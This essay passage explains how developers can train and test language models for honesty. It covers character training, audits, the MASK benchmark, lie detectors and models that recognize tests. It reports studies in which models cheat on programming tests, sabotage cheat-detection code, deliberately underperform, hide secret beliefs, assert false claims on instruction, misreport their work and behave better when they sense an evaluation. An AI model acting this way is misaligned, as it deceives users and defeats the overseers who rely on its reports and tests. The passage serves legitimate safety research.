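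Törnberg runs a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that applies several of these principles, but he has not yet reported whether they make its papers more reliable. The principles also concern agents at work, so a developer has to adapt them for training. The safest to borrow are those that constrain people and organizations, because they do not depend on the model caring about its reputation. Examples are keeping records, allowing appeals, and separating the team that wants a popular product from the team that audits honesty. Reciprocity is less useful inside a single training run, because one developer owns all the participants and none has to earn the right to take part.

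### Honesty as a trait of character

If detection is rare, fear of punishment can't fully explain why most scientists don't make up their data. Some may not need to, because less serious shortcuts get them published. But many care about getting the answer right or, as Merton thought, would be ashamed to cheat. These standards matter most when no one will check the work.

Developers are trying to build a similar professional ethos into models. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. The listed standards include doing careful work even when no one will check it and being honest about mistakes. In this kind of character training, a developer typically describes the desired character, has the model produce answers that fit the description, and trains the model to prefer those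 answers.

There is some evidence that such traits can take hold. In 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained three open models to adopt each of eleven characters, and these withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by instructions alone. One character was malevolent, so the method can strengthen bad traits as well as good ones. More direct evidence comes from the GPT-4.1 model that began to admit to secret objectives after being trained only to admit wrong answers.

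Bad conduct can spread from one setting to another in the same way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 code examples with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a class on security. The code was equally flawed in both cases, but writing it amounted to deceiving someone only in the first.

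Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern later that year in training closer to what companies do. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and when they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, which a developer who tested it only in conversation might have missed.

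Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, probably because cheating with permission does not strengthen a general tendency to break rules. But the model still cheated on the tests, so the user still gets code that only appears to work.

These experiments suggest that developers can't train character separately from everything else. A company may spend weeks training a model to value honesty and then reward it for bluffing on thousands of programming tasks. Scientists face the same conflict when a laboratory praises integrity but promotes whoever publishes most. A scientist can recognize the hypocrisy and resist it, but training acts directly on the dispositions a model would need to resist.

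Character training is still worth doing, because audits check only some answers and a generally honest disposition might cover the rest. Training would also give that disposition to every copy of the model at once, whereas each new scientist has to learn the profession's standards. But all the copies would share any flaw in it, with no equivalent of a more scrupulous colleague in another laboratory to notice the problem. Penalties for honest mistakes may be harmful here too, because they could teach a model to be defensive in general, though as far as is known no one has tested this.

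## How to tell whether the training worked

A model trained with a critic, random audits or a written description of good character may earn more reward because it has become more honest or because it has learned to fool the judge. To find out which, the developer needs tests that played no part in training, and has to prepare most of them before training starts.

### Questions kept out of training

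She should first set aside questions with known answers and keep them from both the policy and the judge during training. If she uses these questions to choose between versions of the model, she needs a second, untouched set to measure how good the version she picks is. Suppose she trains 20 versions that each have a 70 percent chance of getting any question right, and tests them all on the same 300 questions. By luck alone, the highest score will be about 75 percent on average.

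Answers to published test questions leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may read them in training or find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a test of web research worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. Questions the developer writes herself and never puts online are safer.

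Some of the questions should come from subjects where training had no reliable check, because that is where she most needs to know whether to trust the model. She can't grade answers without a check, but she can simulate such a subject by withholding an answer key that exists. For example, she could train with answer keys for mathematics and programming, and save the keys for medicine and law for grading at the end. Good results on familiar subjects may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The calibration training left an error of 3 points on familiar questions but 21 points on unfamiliar ones.

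### A fair comparison

A new method has to beat a plain one that uses the same amount of computing. If a critic doubles the computing needed for each training step, the developer should compare 1,000 steps with a critic to 2,000 steps without one, or to 1,000 steps in which the judge spends twice as long on each answer. Otherwise she may credit the critic with a gain that came from the extra computing.

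The easiest alternative to training is to instruct the model to be honest. In the experiments with automated researchers, such an instruction raised honesty under pressure by about 9 to 12 percentage points, so a training method that gains only 5 points over a model with no instruction may not be worth the effort.

She should also keep training well past the point where the model seems best, because two methods that perform equally well at their peaks can perform very differently later. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy trained without a critic became less accurate after its peak while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts also got worse. She can save copies of the model at regular intervals, test them all, and report the last score along with the best one. The last score matters more if she plans to use the method where she won't have an answer key to help her decide when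 to stop.

### What a model believes and what it says

The MASK benchmark measures honesty apart from accuracy. Applied to the question about aspirin, its method would work like this:

1. Ask the model neutrally, three times, whether a healthy 65-year-old should start taking aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. If the answers differ, record that it has no settled belief.
2. Ask two related questions, such as whether the risk of bleeding cancels the benefit at that age. If these answers don't fit with the first, again record no belief.
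3. Tell the model that it works for a company that sells aspirin and should encourage daily use. Then have a customer ask the same question.
4. Have a judge model decide which position each reply takes, if any. A program then compares these positions.

The model is honest if its reply to the customer matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the truth. Checking honesty doesn't require knowing the truth, so in principle a developer can also do it on questions without an answer key.

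Scale Labs' *MASK* lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96 percent on a set of 500 unpublished questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 percent when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-4.5 Preview scored 57 percent. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4 percent on the published questions in April 2026, level with the best earlier Claude models.

But progress has not been steady. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower honesty rate than for other recent Claude models. The model had become more likely to follow instructions to assert false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake. In its reasoning, it identified the claim as false but considered it "low-harm".

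Other tests of the same model gave mixed results. In simulated conversations, it misled users somewhat less than its predecessors did. In programming tasks where someone had left the solution in the files, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have reported that honesty had improved, had worsened, or had been poor all along, depending on the test.

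A high MASK score can also include many cases in which the model did not plainly state a belief. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so it counts evasive replies and questions on which the model had no settled belief. Scale Labs put these at about 25 to 35 percent of cases. If a model scores 95 percent and 30 percent of its cases are of this kind, it plainly stated its belief in only 65 percent. Training a model to dodge questions would raise its score, so a developer should report lies, honest answers and evasions separately.

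The judge makes mistakes too. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time. A gap of one or two points between models may therefore not reflect a real difference.

Somebody also has to read the model's answers, because a damaged model can still have a low lie rate. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested a way of training models not to lie under pressure. One variant gave a model called QwQ a low lie rate but damaged it. In 32 percent of attempts under pressure, the model's reasoning never ended, and about 10 percent of its replies answered a question that nobody had asked.

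The method's main limitation is that it assumes the model's neutral answer is what the model believes. A model that lies even when nobody is pressing it would pass, because its two answers would agree.

### Detectors that look for lies

A lie detector might catch such a model by looking at something other than its answers. To test a detector, researchers need examples of real lies, which are hard to make. If they train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, or may learn the phrase as a reflex. In either case the model may not be lying, so a detector that finds no lie could be right.

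*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found limited evidence that most existing models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The researchers therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some secretly believed that the user was a woman, and some that the user was a man. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, or made up citations about AI safety. Each model discussed its secret in its private reasoning and denied it when asked.

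The researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "allée" for "went", though nobody had mentioned gender. Across such tasks, the older Qwen models with a gender secret acted on it in 60 percent of cases, and the newer ones did so in 78 percent.

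Three of the four detectors used signals from inside the model or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The table shows their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Lies told on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
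| Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training was not the only reason for the drop. When the researchers gave ordinary models written instructions to keep the same secrets about gender, the "did you lie?" detector still scored 0.85. The other two detectors, which could recognize some other kinds of lie, already scored close to chance.

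The fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning along with the answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only lies where the model's real belief was visible in its reasoning. A model that lied without writing down that belief would not have been in the test.

The study may overstate how well all four detectors work, because nobody trained the models to evade them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

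Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help in a wider audit. That seems right. All four detectors worked better on instructed lies when the model was more capable, so the approach could improve. For now, a clean result from a detector doesn't prove that the training worked.

### How many answers to audit

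The alternative is to audit a sample of answers thoroughly. If 1 percent of answers are lies, each audited answer has a 99 percent chance of not being one. The chance that n audited answers include at least one lie is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a model lies in 1 percent of its answers, a developer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one lie needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 answers. That is just over 298, so the developer needs 299. Dividing 3 by the lie rate gives about the same number, 300.

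| Share of answers that are lies | Audits needed if the check catches every lie | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If an evaluator finds no lies in 300 answers, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a model that answers a million questions a day would still tell 5,000 lies a day.

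Comparing two models requires auditing many more answers than catching a single lie does. If one model lies in 1 percent of its answers and the other in 2 percent, a sample of 300 answers from each will contain about three lies for the first and six for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

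A mediocre detector can reduce the work of finding a lie. Suppose it catches 82 percent of lies and clears 82 percent of honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies, it flags 82 lies and 1,782 honest answers. More than 95 percent of the flags are false alarms, so the developer shouldn't punish the model for a flag alone. But 4.4 percent of the flagged answers are lies, so auditing 67 of them gives her the same 95 percent chance of finding a lie. She still needs the random sample to estimate how often the model lies, because the detector may miss some kinds of lie altogether.

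### Models that recognize a test

This arithmetic holds only if the model lies as often in an audit as elsewhere. Suppose it lies in 1 percent of real conversations but recognizes nine audit questions out of ten and answers those honestly. Its lie rate in the audit is 0.1 percent, and 299 answers have about a 26 percent chance of including a lie. If the model recognizes every audit question, no sample is large enough to catch a lie.

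Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had started with almost no such awareness and come close to American ones within months.

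Models can also become more aware of being tested as training goes on. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20 percent of the time at first and 80 percent of the time later. If a developer keeps training past the peak, her later tests may therefore be less reliable than her earlier ones.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently, and it can behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent ran into a warning or a restriction and had to decide what to do. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results if the information was right and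 worsened them if it was wrong. A model might, for instance, mistake a blocked command for a test of persistence and look for a way around it.

More recent evidence suggests that the newest models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The findings may also fit the OpenAI result, since the added line hints at what the test measures.

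On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first, peralice suspected that some of the remaining cases were grading errors, because the model's description of its work sounded fine, but the numbers in that description differed from those in its code. The model also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had an unintentional flaw. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognizable traps.

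Anthropic's investigators look inside the model for awareness that it is being tested. They found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

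The same paper describes one possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it is less certain to work on a model that developed the behavior without being deliberately trained to.

A simpler remedy is to audit real conversations. If the developer picks them at random after they have ended, the model had no sign of a test to recognize when it answered. She can take her time checking the facts, then ask the model the same questions neutrally in a new conversation to see whether its original answers matched what it believes. Real users will see any lies before she does, so she should start with a small release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring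 during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

### Matched groups under different rules

These tests can show whether one model is honest. To find out whether a critic or an audit made it honest, developers can take the matched comparisons that Törnberg proposes for groups of AI agents and adapt them to training.

Suppose a developer wants to compare critics and random audits. She makes copies of one starting model and trains them in four ways, with a critic, with audits, with both and with neither. Every copy gets the same questions, the same judge and the same computing budget. At the end, she might find these lie rates under pressure (the numbers are invented):

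| | No audits | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8% | 5% |
| Judge with a critic | 6% | 5% |

The critic reduces lying by two points when there are no audits, but doesn't reduce it further when there are audits. A developer who tested the critic only by itself would have recommended using both. Two rules can also have a large effect together even if each does little alone. Törnberg recommends testing combinations for this reason.

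Each training method needs several runs, and the number of runs matters more than the number of answers. A thousand answers from one model show how that model behaves, but another run under the same rules might turn out differently. If lie rates typically vary by two percentage points between such runs, a comparison using five runs per method would often miss a true difference of two points. Using 16 runs per method would detect it about four times in five. That many runs is practical with small models, and a researcher could then repeat the most promising comparison at full size.

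The researcher should choose the measures in advance, as in a registered report, and the people who grade the answers shouldn't know which group each answer came from. She should score accuracy, honesty and awareness of being tested separately. The last score is needed because a rule might reduce lying in tests only by making models better at recognizing them.

Groups of agents that work together need further tests. Törnberg suggests giving them problems whose solutions can be checked independently and manuscripts that contain known errors, and testing separately whether they keep to the goals people have set. He also suggests that researchers try to manipulate the groups and watch for habits that no rule covers, such as agents trading favorable reviews.

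The DeepMind study of debate was a small version of such an experiment, but it covered only mathematics and included a single run for the answer key. A natural next step would be to extend it to medicine or law and measure honesty as well as accuracy.
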